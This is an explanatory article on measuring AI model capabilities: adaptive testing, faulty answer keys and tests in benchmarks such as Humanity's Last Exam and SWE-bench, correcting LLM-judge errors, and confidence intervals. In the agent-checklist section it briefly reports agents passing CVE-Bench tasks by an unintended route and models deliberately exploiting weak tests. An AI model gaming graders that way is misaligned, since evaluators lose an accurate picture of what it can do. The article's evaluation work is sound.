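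The evaluator first tests the model on two capabilities. A statistical method called Gaussian process regression then estimates the scores everywhere else on the map, with a margin of error that widens with distance from the tested points. The program next tests the model on the capability whose result should shrink the margins most across the whole map, then repeats the process.

In a trial with the model o3-mini, the researchers made half of the capabilities available for testing and used the other half to check the predictions. This rule for choosing what to test next reduced the uncertainty faster than the simpler rule of always testing the most uncertain point, but the two rules reduced the prediction error at about the same rate. The trial was small, and the researchers expect the method to be useful mainly when there are far more topics than anyone can test. The method also assumes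 that a model does about equally well on similar topics, so it could miss an isolated weakness.

The researchers checked 180 of the problems by solving them by hand. The automatic check had approved 159 of these, only one of which was wrong, and rejected 21, of which 14 were fine. Discarding good problems wastes some money, and it could also distort the test if the checker tends to reject hard ones. Many problems within a capability also resembled each other, so adding more of them provides less information than adding the same number of distinct problems would.

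### Where the savings fail

Methods that learn from earlier models' results rely on the same items being hard for a new model. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 ways of estimating a full score from 50 items, on 19 benchmarks with results from at least 84 models each. Most methods worked when the new models resembled the old ones. One of the best and simplest used the old models' results to fit an equation that predicts the full score from 50 random items. Its average error was 37% smaller than that of the plain average of 50 items.

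The researchers then fitted the methods on weaker models and applied them to the strongest. Most methods now did no better than the plain average. One method, which uses the random sample to correct its own predictions, kept a modest advantage. This is a serious limitation for anyone testing a new leading model, which is by definition stronger than the models used for fitting.

*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far difficulty had shifted on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming-contest problems labeled easy, medium or hard by people. The study estimated the ability of 66 models from their results on the easy and medium problems, then used those estimates to predict their results on the hard ones. Models released after September 2024 solved about 25% of the hard problems, compared with a prediction of about 18%. An evaluator who relied on a short test of easier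 problems would have underestimated these models.

The shift was real but fairly small. On a separate set of agent tasks, Meng and colleagues found that a single rising ability explained most of what had looked like extra progress on hard tasks. Old difficulty values are therefore still useful, but they need checking. One way to check them is to add 100 randomly chosen items to the short test. If the short test predicts a score of 60% and the model gets 80 of the 100 right, the old values no longer fit.

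Rules that favor items with low token use can also fill a test with questions that are much too easy. For example, a long task that matches the model's ability perfectly might have information of 0.56 but take 100,000 tokens, while a question that is much too easy has information of only 0.10 but takes 1,000 tokens. The easy question provides about 18 times as much information per token, so the program will choose it and others like it until they run out.

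Krumdick and colleagues saw a mild form of this. Harder algebra problems and a benchmark that combines reading with arithmetic were among the program's most frequent choices when it ignored cost, but not when it counted cost. Most of their questions were short, and they caution that long tasks may need abilities these questions don't measure. Two models may answer short questions equally well even if only one can finish a ten-hour programming job. A test without long tasks would miss that difference and understate what the stronger model can do.

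For agents, Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks and kept the ranking of agents close to the original. This reduction is much smaller than for plain questions, where Hugging Face cites 100- to 200-fold reductions in computing with nearly the same ranking. Absolute scores were much harder to predict than rankings, especially for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, and Ndzomga advises against using the method for claims about absolute ability. The full benchmark also needs to be run after a sudden jump in ability, which can make the chosen tasks obsolete.

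The filter improves rankings largely by removing the hardest tasks, since a rare success on one of them is weak evidence of which of two agents is better overall. But that rare success is the evidence an evaluator needs for a claim about the best a model can do. She can pay for both by splitting the budget. In the example of 100 agent tasks at about $7 per run, one attempt at each of 40 tasks of medium difficulty costs about $270 and lets her compare the model with earlier ones. The rest of the $3,400 pays for about 45 attempts at each of the ten hardest tasks, or fewer if those runs are longer.

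## Checking the questions, the answer keys and the grading

Repeated attempts at a hard task are wasted if its answer key is wrong, and they won't reveal the error. A model that gives the right answer every time will be marked wrong every time, just like a model that can't do the task. An evaluator therefore has to check the questions, answer keys and grader before calculating a margin of error, which covers only chance variation.

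### What a few wrong keys do to a score

Suppose 6% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, and a model answers 95% of the questions correctly. It scores 95% on the items with correct keys. On the others, it is marked correct only when its answer matches the wrong key, say 5% of the time. Its score is 0.94 × 95% + 0.06 × 5% = 89.6%, which is 5.4 points too low. A model that answers 40% of the questions correctly would score 37.9%, only about two points too low.

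About 55% of the stronger model's recorded failures are on items with wrong keys, compared with 9% of the weaker model's. If a developer halves a model's real mistakes from 10% to 5%, the model's recorded failures fall by less than a third, from 15.1% to 10.4%. Even a perfect model would score only about 94%, and an evaluator who didn't know that some keys were wrong might conclude that progress had stalled.

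Real benchmarks show the same pattern. On the hard image-recognition sets in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 31% to 48% of the five most accurate models' errors were on images flagged as mislabeled, depending on the set.

### Audits of expert-written questions

Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions in over a hundred subjects. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the organizers tested each submission on several leading models and sent it to human reviewers only if the models failed. This left about 13,000 questions for review.

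Removing the questions that models answer correctly makes a benchmark harder, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 30 of which have wrong keys. If the models solve 80% of the 970 sound questions, 194 of those remain. Nearly all of the 30 faulty questions remain too, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. The share of wrong keys has then risen from 3% to about 13% before any reviewer sees the questions.

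Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, later checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with one of its agents and a group of experts. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, with a margin of 3.7 points. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) adds that the research supported about half of the answers, and that the other 20% or so depended on interpretation.

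Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, then ran its own check and reported an 18% error rate. On a health-focused subset, the rate rose from 18% to 25% when the check was designed more like FutureHouse's. The error rate for such questions depends partly on how many experts must disagree with an answer key before the auditor counts it as wrong.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The number of revisions overstates the number of wrong answer keys, since some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. The uncertain questions aren't necessarily faulty. The team revised questions only in five scientific and technical fields, where experts could settle the answer.

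One revised question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the draft would be accepted if the same model filled both roles. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. The reviewers changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct for the algorithm in theory. The original answer has some basis in practice, so the question should have specified theory or practice.

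Scores on the full text-only set rose by 7 to 10 points on average after the revisions. GPT-5.2, for instance, rose from 33% to 43%. On questions where the wording or the answer had changed, scores rose by 30 to 40 points. The seven models with published results kept the same ranking. Because the reviewers had seen answers from leading models, their corrections may lean somewhat toward the answers models tend to give, although experts made the final decisions.

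*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's average on the exam's physics questions rose from 47% to 79% after experts excluded flawed questions and corrected the grading. Claude Fable 5's rose from 47% to 76%. On three other physics benchmarks, the experts examined 152 apparent failures and attributed only four to the model. Two of these benchmarks used rule-based programs to grade answers, and those programs caused most of the apparent failures there, so evaluators can't assume that a rule-based grader is accurate.

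Even careful benchmark developers can underestimate their error rate. Epoch AI had mathematicians review every problem in its FrontierMath benchmark, then reviewed a random sample again and concluded that about one problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, the company had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of the company's posts, reports that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar.

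These audits are strong evidence that published scores on hard questions have been too low. But auditors who look mainly at failures can only raise a score. Suppose a model passes 800 of 1,000 items, and an evaluator rechecks the 200 failures and finds that 60 were right. She raises the score from 80% to 86%. If 40 of the 800 passes were wrong, the true score is 82%, but she won't know unless she also checks a sample of passes.

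### Finding faulty items before the test

The most direct check is to have people answer the questions without seeing the key. For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues had four people try each of 315 candidate questions with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. A separate reviewer compared their answers with the key and decided whether each mismatch was a human mistake or a fault in the question. The researchers removed the 20% of questions that fewer than three people had solved. On the 136 questions in the final benchmark, 50 of the 544 human answers were still wrong, but the reviewer attributed all of them to human error.

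Checking every question is practical when each takes a minute, but much less so when each takes an expert a day. In that case, evaluators can use earlier results to decide which questions to check first. A question is suspicious if strong models fail it more often than weak ones do, or if several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) presents a statistical screen of this kind. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabeled or had no objectively correct answer, compared with 3% of the items it didn't flag. Among the 200 most suspicious items, the figure was 95%. Many of the errors came from older datasets whose labels the benchmark's makers had copied unchanged. An evaluator who corrects an answer key should therefore look for the same item in other benchmarks.

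Models can share a misconception, so their agreement doesn't prove that an answer key is wrong. A subject expert should make the final decision, preferably without knowing which answer came from the key and which from the models.

### Tests that reject working code

Software benchmarks have tests instead of answer keys. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. It succeeds if its version passes hidden tests, most of which the project's developers wrote to check their own solution.

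The benchmark had already been through one round of checking. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that serious faults remained. The company selected 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. A second team checked every fault they reported. The engineers found material faults in 59.4% of the problems:

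| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem never mentions. |
| Tests demand something the problem doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The original change fixed three problems, and the tests check all three, but the model is told about only one. |
| Other faults | 5.1% | – |

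The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the leading models were close to the most that a model could score by skill alone.

The limit isn't strict, because a model can pass an unfair test if it guesses or has memorized what the test requires. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning included details from the project's later release notes.

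OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after finding similar faults there. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. After AI agents investigated each of these, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each task independently of the agents and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

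The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had nevertheless reached 80.3%, so models must have been passing some of the broken tasks. In 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, which made the task easier because an incomplete fix could pass. The agents reported this fault in only 4.1% of the tasks, which suggests that automated audits may be better at finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too weak.

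### Tests that accept code maintainers would reject

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, can help measure the opposite error. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the testing organization METR asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers accepted each change or asked for revisions, as they would in their normal work, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

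The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had adopted all 47. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The models scored about 24 points lower with maintainers than with automatic tests after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have gone into the projects.

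This is partly grading error and partly a difference in what counts as success. Some changes passed the tests but didn't fix the reported problem, or broke other code. These are false passes, because a pass is supposed to mean that the model resolved the issue. Other changes worked but were too long or ignored the project's style. Passing these was correct, since the benchmark isn't presented as a measure of style, but a company that wants code it can use without editing needs the stricter standard. The Decoder notes that many of the rejections were for functional errors.

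The results don't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. METR thinks better prompts and other elicitation could resolve many of the quality problems. All the models are also more than a year old.

METR also had maintainers review a few changes that had failed the tests. They would have accepted a change for only one of 27 problems (3.7%). This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that many of the tests reject correct solutions, because a model can fail an unfair test with code that is also wrong. OpenAI's engineers judged whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular rejected change was good enough to adopt. METR's sample was also very small, and the 95% confidence interval goes up to about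 19%.

### A checklist for agent tasks

The tools, files and websites that agents use in a benchmark can introduce faults of their own. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) groups these faults by which of two kinds of validity they undermine. A benchmark has task validity when an agent can complete each task if and only if it has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity when a pass means that the agent completed the task. The paper's checklist covers both, as well as how clearly the benchmark's makers report its limits.

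The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. The researchers then ran experiments to measure how much some of the faults changed the scores. They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into websites.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
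| τ-bench Airline | An agent that does nothing passes the tasks that are impossible by design. | Up to 38 points too high |
| KernelBench | Tests of code for graphics chips change the input numbers but not their arrangement. | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench, before repair | A check looks for an attack command in a log, even if the command never ran. | 32.5 points too high |
| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty answers. | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
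| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Real websites have changed, breaking 13 of 46 tasks. | 28 points too low |

In τ-bench, some customers ask for things that the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct response is to leave the booking alone. The grader checks only whether the booking has changed, so an agent that returned an empty response scored 38%, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

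Many of these faults are easy to find. Evaluators can run an agent that does nothing, another that lists every possible answer, and a program that carries out a known correct solution. The first two should score close to zero, and the third should score 100%. Evaluators should also read transcripts when agents fail easy tasks or pass very hard ones. In CVE-Bench, transcripts showed that agents could get credit for one attack by contacting a server directly, when they were supposed to make the website contact it. Closing that gap lowered success rates by 10%. Some models also exploit weak tests deliberately.

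Developers of newer benchmarks have begun to use the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a separate agent does the scoring with a standard program instead of code that the tested agent wrote. It also acknowledges, as the checklist's reporting section requires, that the benchmark lacks a human baseline.

### Validating an LLM judge

When an answer can't be checked with a simple key or test, an LLM judge usually grades it, and the evaluator has to find out how often the judge is wrong. To do this, the evaluator has two experts grade each answer in a random sample from the models being tested, without seeing the judge's grades. The experts settle disagreements by a rule the evaluator chose in advance.

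Agreement among the experts shows how precise the marking can be. If they disagree on 15% of the answers, the question or the grading guidance probably needs work. A better judge won't fix this, because nobody has clearly defined a correct answer.

The evaluator then compares the judge's marks with the settled ones. Overall agreement is a poor measure of the judge. If only 5% of the answers are correct, a judge that fails every answer agrees with the experts 95% of the time. She therefore needs two separate figures:

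- Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes. If it is 0.90, the judge wrongly fails 10% of correct answers.
- Specificity is the share of wrong answers that the judge fails. If it is 0.95, the judge wrongly passes 5% of wrong answers.

The judge's overall pass rate combines the correct answers it passes with the wrong answers it passes. Solving for the share of correct answers gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for LLM judges:

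true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the effect depends heavily on the score:

| Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1% |
| 33% | 33% |
| 40% | 41% |
| 86% | 95% |

When 33% of a model's answers are correct, the judge's false passes and false fails cancel out. If fewer are correct, there are more wrong answers to pass by mistake, so the score is too high. If more are correct, the score is too low. The same judge can therefore make a weak model look capable of something it can hardly do, and hide most of a strong model's lead.

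The corrected rate can only be as accurate as the estimates of the two error rates. Suppose the evaluator estimated them from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. Even if the judge had marked an unlimited number of other answers, the 95% interval around the corrected 1% would run from zero to about 6%, so she couldn't tell whether the model has any ability at all. At such low scores, nearly all the uncertainty comes from false passes, so Lee and colleagues' method would use most of the expert marking on wrong answers. With about 183 wrong and 17 correct answers, the interval would shrink to between zero and about 5%.

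Correcting a poor judge's scores may not be worthwhile. Lee and colleagues compared their correction method with simply averaging the experts' marks. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85% before the corrected score can be more precise than the experts' average. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

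### Combining a few expert marks with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference is another way to use a small sample of expert marks to correct a large number of automatic ones. In its simplest form, the evaluator subtracts the judge's average mark from the experts' average on the sample, then adds the difference to the judge's average for the whole test.

Suppose a judge marks 5,000 answers and passes 40%. Experts mark a random 200 of them and pass 87, while the judge passed 84 of the same 200. The judge's pass rate in the sample was 1.5 points too low, so the corrected score is 41.5%. If the judge wrongly failed eight answers in the sample and wrongly passed five, the margin of error is a little under four points. The experts' marks alone would have given 43.5%, with a margin of nearly seven points. The corrected score is more precise because it uses the experts' marks only to estimate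 the judge's average error, and the judge's error varies much less from answer to answer than correctness does.

The sample has to come from the test that the evaluator wants to correct. Suppose she reuses it for a much stronger model that is right 90% of the time. With the sensitivity and specificity from the earlier example, the judge passes 81.5% of this model's answers. Adding the 1.5-point correction from the reused sample gives 83%, which is seven points too low, because the stronger model gives more correct answers that the judge can wrongly fail. The Rogan–Gladen formula still gives 90%, as long as the judge's two error rates haven't changed.

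But the judge's error rates can differ between models too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to justify using the same error rates for several models, and to report the rates with confidence intervals. This matters most when two models are nearly tied. Suppose two models each answer 40% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers from both. If the second model's wrong answers are more persuasive, so that the judge accepts 10% of them but only 5% of the first model's, the observed scores are 39% for the first model and 42% for the second. Testing both models on more questions would narrow the intervals around those scores but would not remove the second model's false lead.

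## Calculating the statistical uncertainty

Luck can also give a model a false lead, but an evaluator can calculate how large a lead luck is likely to produce. A score depends partly on which items the benchmark happens to contain, since another set of the same kind might have suited the model better or worse. It also depends on the run, since the model may solve an item in one run and fail it in the next.

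### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The choice of items counts as luck only if the claim goes beyond those items. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, also known as NIST AI 800-3, therefore distinguish two quantities:

- Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on exactly the items in the benchmark.
- Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark.

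Most readers of a score need generalized accuracy, because they will use the model on other tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) mentions two exceptions: a driving-theory test whose questions are public, and a list of important unsolved problems.

If the evaluator runs each of *n* items *K* times, the average score has this variance:

variance = (between-item variance + within-item variance / K) / n

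The between-item variance measures how much the model's chance of success varies from item to item, and the within-item variance measures how much its results on the same item vary from run to run. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the formula by treating the items as a random draw from a much larger population, so it applies to generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the items are fixed, so only the within-item term counts.

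The table gives the standard errors, in percentage points, for a hypothetical model that scores 50% on 100 items, with a between-item variance of 0.15 and a within-item variance of 0.10.

| Design | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 run each | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 items, 5 runs each | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 items, unlimited runs | 3.9 | 0 |
| 500 items, 1 run each | 2.2 | 1.4 |

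With five runs per item, the evaluator can report a score of 50% plus or minus 3 points for these 100 items, but plus or minus 8 points for similar items in general.

### When to buy runs and when to buy items

Five hundred runs give a much more precise estimate of generalized accuracy if they cover 500 items once than if they cover 100 items five times. An evaluator with plenty of items should therefore spread her runs over as many of them as possible. Repeated runs are worthwhile when the claim concerns only a fixed set of items, when she can't get more items, or when she needs to know how consistent the model is. The Princeton researchers who commented on NIST's draft guide use five runs per task to measure consistency.

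If she has to write the items herself, the number of runs per item that minimizes the variance for a fixed budget is K = √((within-item variance / between-item variance) × (cost of an item / cost of a run)). With the variances above, K is about six when an item costs $100 to write and each run costs $2.

A common mistake is to treat 500 answers to 100 items as 500 independent results. This gives a standard error of 2.2 points when the correct figure for generalized accuracy is 4.1. Miller recommends averaging the runs of each item and calculating the standard error from the 100 averages.

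Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature setting to make its answers vary less. For example, the model's chance of being right might be spread evenly between 0% and 100% across a set of true-or-false items. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each item either always right or always wrong. The within-item variance falls from 1/6 to zero, but the between-item variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total stays the same, and extra runs can no longer reduce any of it.

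Lowering the temperature can also shift the score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that one coding agent solved 31.4% of its tasks at the recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without reasoning first, Miller suggests using the probability the model gives to the correct option as the score. This removes the within-item variance without changing the model's behavior.

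### What mixed models add

Keller and colleagues compared averages of this kind with generalized linear mixed models, a method that is well established in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple version describes a model's chance *p* of answering an item correctly like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model + easiness of the item

The formula resembles the one in item response theory, but its purpose here is to measure uncertainty. The method assumes that the items' easiness values follow a bell curve and estimates its width, rather than treating each value as a separate unknown. The evaluator fits the abilities and the width to all the answers together, then averages *p* over the curve. The result is the score she should expect on new items from the same population, with an interval that reflects how precisely the data determine the ability and the width.

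The study applied both approaches to simulated data and to 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (a set of difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The two approaches gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the mixed models often gave narrower intervals, as a chart in NIST's summary shows for GPQA-Diamond. NIST also notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a report has to specify which measure it uses.

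The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. If half the items are trivial and half are nearly impossible, a single bell curve describes their difficulty badly and the interval may be wrong. Unlike a plain average, the method provides some ways to check its assumptions.

Mixed models also separate the variance between items from the variance between runs on the same item. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether logical arguments are valid. Their results on the table task varied less between runs and more between items than their results on the logic task. Extra runs would therefore help more on the logic task, and extra items would help more on the table task.

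The estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the labels that GPQA-Diamond's question writers assigned. An evaluator who selects items by such labels may not get the ones that are hard for models.

### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models answer the same items, their scores are not independent, because both tend to do better on the easy ones. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) compares this to a medical trial that measures the same patients before and after treatment. The evaluator should therefore analyze the difference between the two models' scores on each item.

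Suppose two models answer 500 items once each:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 300 | 60 |
| A wrong | 35 | 105 |

Model A scores 72% and Model B 67% on the same 500 items. If the evaluator treats the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points and the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 11, so B might be the better model. The paired calculation uses the difference on each item, which is 1, 0 or −1. The models' results differ on 95 items, so the variance of these differences is 95/500 − 0.05², or 0.1875. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.9 points and an interval from about 1 to 9. This interval excludes zero, which supports the conclusion that A is better on items of this kind.

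Often only the average scores are public, but the paired standard error can still be estimated. Wang examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the paired standard error is close to the standard error of one model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.0 points in the example. This estimate applies to models with similar scores that answer each item once.

Pairing also makes repeated runs more valuable. It cancels much of the variation in item difficulty, and Wang found that most of the remaining variation usually comes from the models' varying answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models has to differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to find a significant difference. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, or to between 2 and 4 when combined with averaging many runs. The main source of the remaining variation depends on the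 settings, however. On another coding benchmark, the choice of items mattered more than the varying answers at a temperature of 0.2, but less at 0.8.

### How many items a comparison needs

Miller gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a true difference of δ between two models. For an 80% chance of detecting it and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, it is:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²A/K + σ²B/K) / δ²

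Here ω² is the variance, across items, of the difference between the two models' chances of success. The terms σ²A and σ²B are the models' within-item variances. If both models' chances of success are spread evenly between 0% and 100% and have a correlation of 0.5, ω² is 1/12 and each σ² is 1/6. The formula then gives these approximate numbers of items:

| Runs per item | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points |
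|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,630 | 1,310 | 330 |
| 5 | 1,310 | 470 | 120 |
| 10 | 1,020 | 370 | 90 |
| Unlimited | 730 | 260 | 65 |

Miller calculates that 969 items are enough to detect a 3-point difference, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The calculation assumes no variation between runs and uses 1/9 for ω², although a correlation of 0.5 gives 1/12. Correcting ω² reduces the number of items needed to about 730, but with one ordinary run per item, the number is about five times that. Many agent benchmarks have fewer than 500 tasks, so running each task once can reliably detect only large differences.

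The evaluator should do this calculation before paying for the test. If she needs to detect a 3-point difference and has only 200 items, no number of runs will be enough, and she should look for more items or make a weaker claim.

### Items that come in groups

All these formulas assume that the items are independent, but a reading test may ask five questions about each of 100 passages. In the extreme case, a model gets all five questions on a passage right or all five wrong, depending on whether it understood the passage. The 500 questions then contain no more information than 100 would. At a score of 50%, the true standard error is 5 points, while the ordinary formula gives 2.2.

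For every pair of items in the same group, Miller's correction multiplies the two items' differences from the average score. If the items in a group tend to succeed or fail together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems translated into ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

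Groups can also arise from how an evaluator runs a test. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models reason in games, repeated trials shared the same game, prompt and history. Intervals that accounted for this grouping were typically about four times as wide as those that treated every trial as independent.

The prompt's wording, the choice of judge and the temperature can shift many results at once too. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) includes all three in its breakdown of the variance. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), that study found that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. A reported margin of 4 points should then be between 7 and 10 points. An evaluator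 who tests only one prompt can't see this part of the uncertainty.

### Small benchmarks and very high scores

The usual interval of ±1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few items or scores are extreme. A model that gets 19 of 20 items right has an interval from 85% to 105%, but a score above 100% is impossible. If it gets all 20 right, the interval shrinks to exactly 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

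In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true scores and checked how often each kind of interval contained them. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items it did so even less often. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which runs from 76% to 99% for 19 correct answers out of 20, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all true scores as equally likely.

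Miller, by contrast, recommends the usual interval for benchmarks with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works well with thousands of questions. They still advise against it, arguing that the alternatives are just as easy to calculate and no worse on large benchmarks, and that nobody can say in advance exactly how many questions are enough.

Researchers agree less on which alternative is best. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) found that the Wilson interval's coverage fell to 89% in an extreme case with 11 items. It favors the slightly wider Agresti–Coull interval, whose coverage never fell below 92.5%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the Wilson interval for a single model's score on 15 to 100 items. For paired comparisons of right-or-wrong answers, Arawjo found that a method by Bonett and Price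 did better in the worst cases than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues.

These differences are small compared with the error from using the wrong kind of interval. Arawjo and Bowyer et al. also both advise against the ordinary bootstrap on small benchmarks. This popular method draws new samples from the existing results to see how much the average changes. Its intervals were too narrow in both sets of simulations.

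Arawjo warns that significance tests on uncorrected rating-scale scores from LLM judges often had the highest risk of a false finding when the judge's agreement with human raters was 0.80 to 0.90, which many would call almost perfect. High agreement therefore doesn't justify skipping the corrections for a judge's errors.

### What zero successes rule out

For a dangerous capability, the result is often zero. An evaluator can then calculate the highest success rate that would still produce *n* failures in a row 5% of the time, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is a one-sided 95% upper bound:

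| Result | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 14% |
| 0 of 100 | 3% |
| 0 of 300 | 1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. A success rate below the 3% bound could still be a serious risk, because an attacker may be able to try 100 times or more.

The bound holds only for the kind of items and the conditions tested, so it doesn't cover a better prompt or a larger token budget.

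The attempts also have to be independent. If the 100 failures come from running five items 20 times each, the 3% bound applies to the average over those five items. The 100 attempts may give little more information about other items of the same kind than five attempts would, and the bound after 0 successes in 5 attempts is 45%.

### How much agent scores vary between identical runs

Agents take many steps, so a small difference early in a run can change the rest of it. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero on the same software bug. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then in one run the model looked in a single file and ended with a faulty fix, while in the other it searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

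The researchers tested every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs. Depending on the combination, the lowest and highest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, which corresponds to a within-item variance of about 0.11, close to the 0.10 in the earlier example.

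The researchers calculate that, at that level of variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine passes through the benchmark for each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures account only for variation between runs, so they apply to benchmark accuracy. Nine passes can show that one agent is better on these 500 bugs, but to claim that it is better on other bugs, evaluators also have to account for the choice of items.

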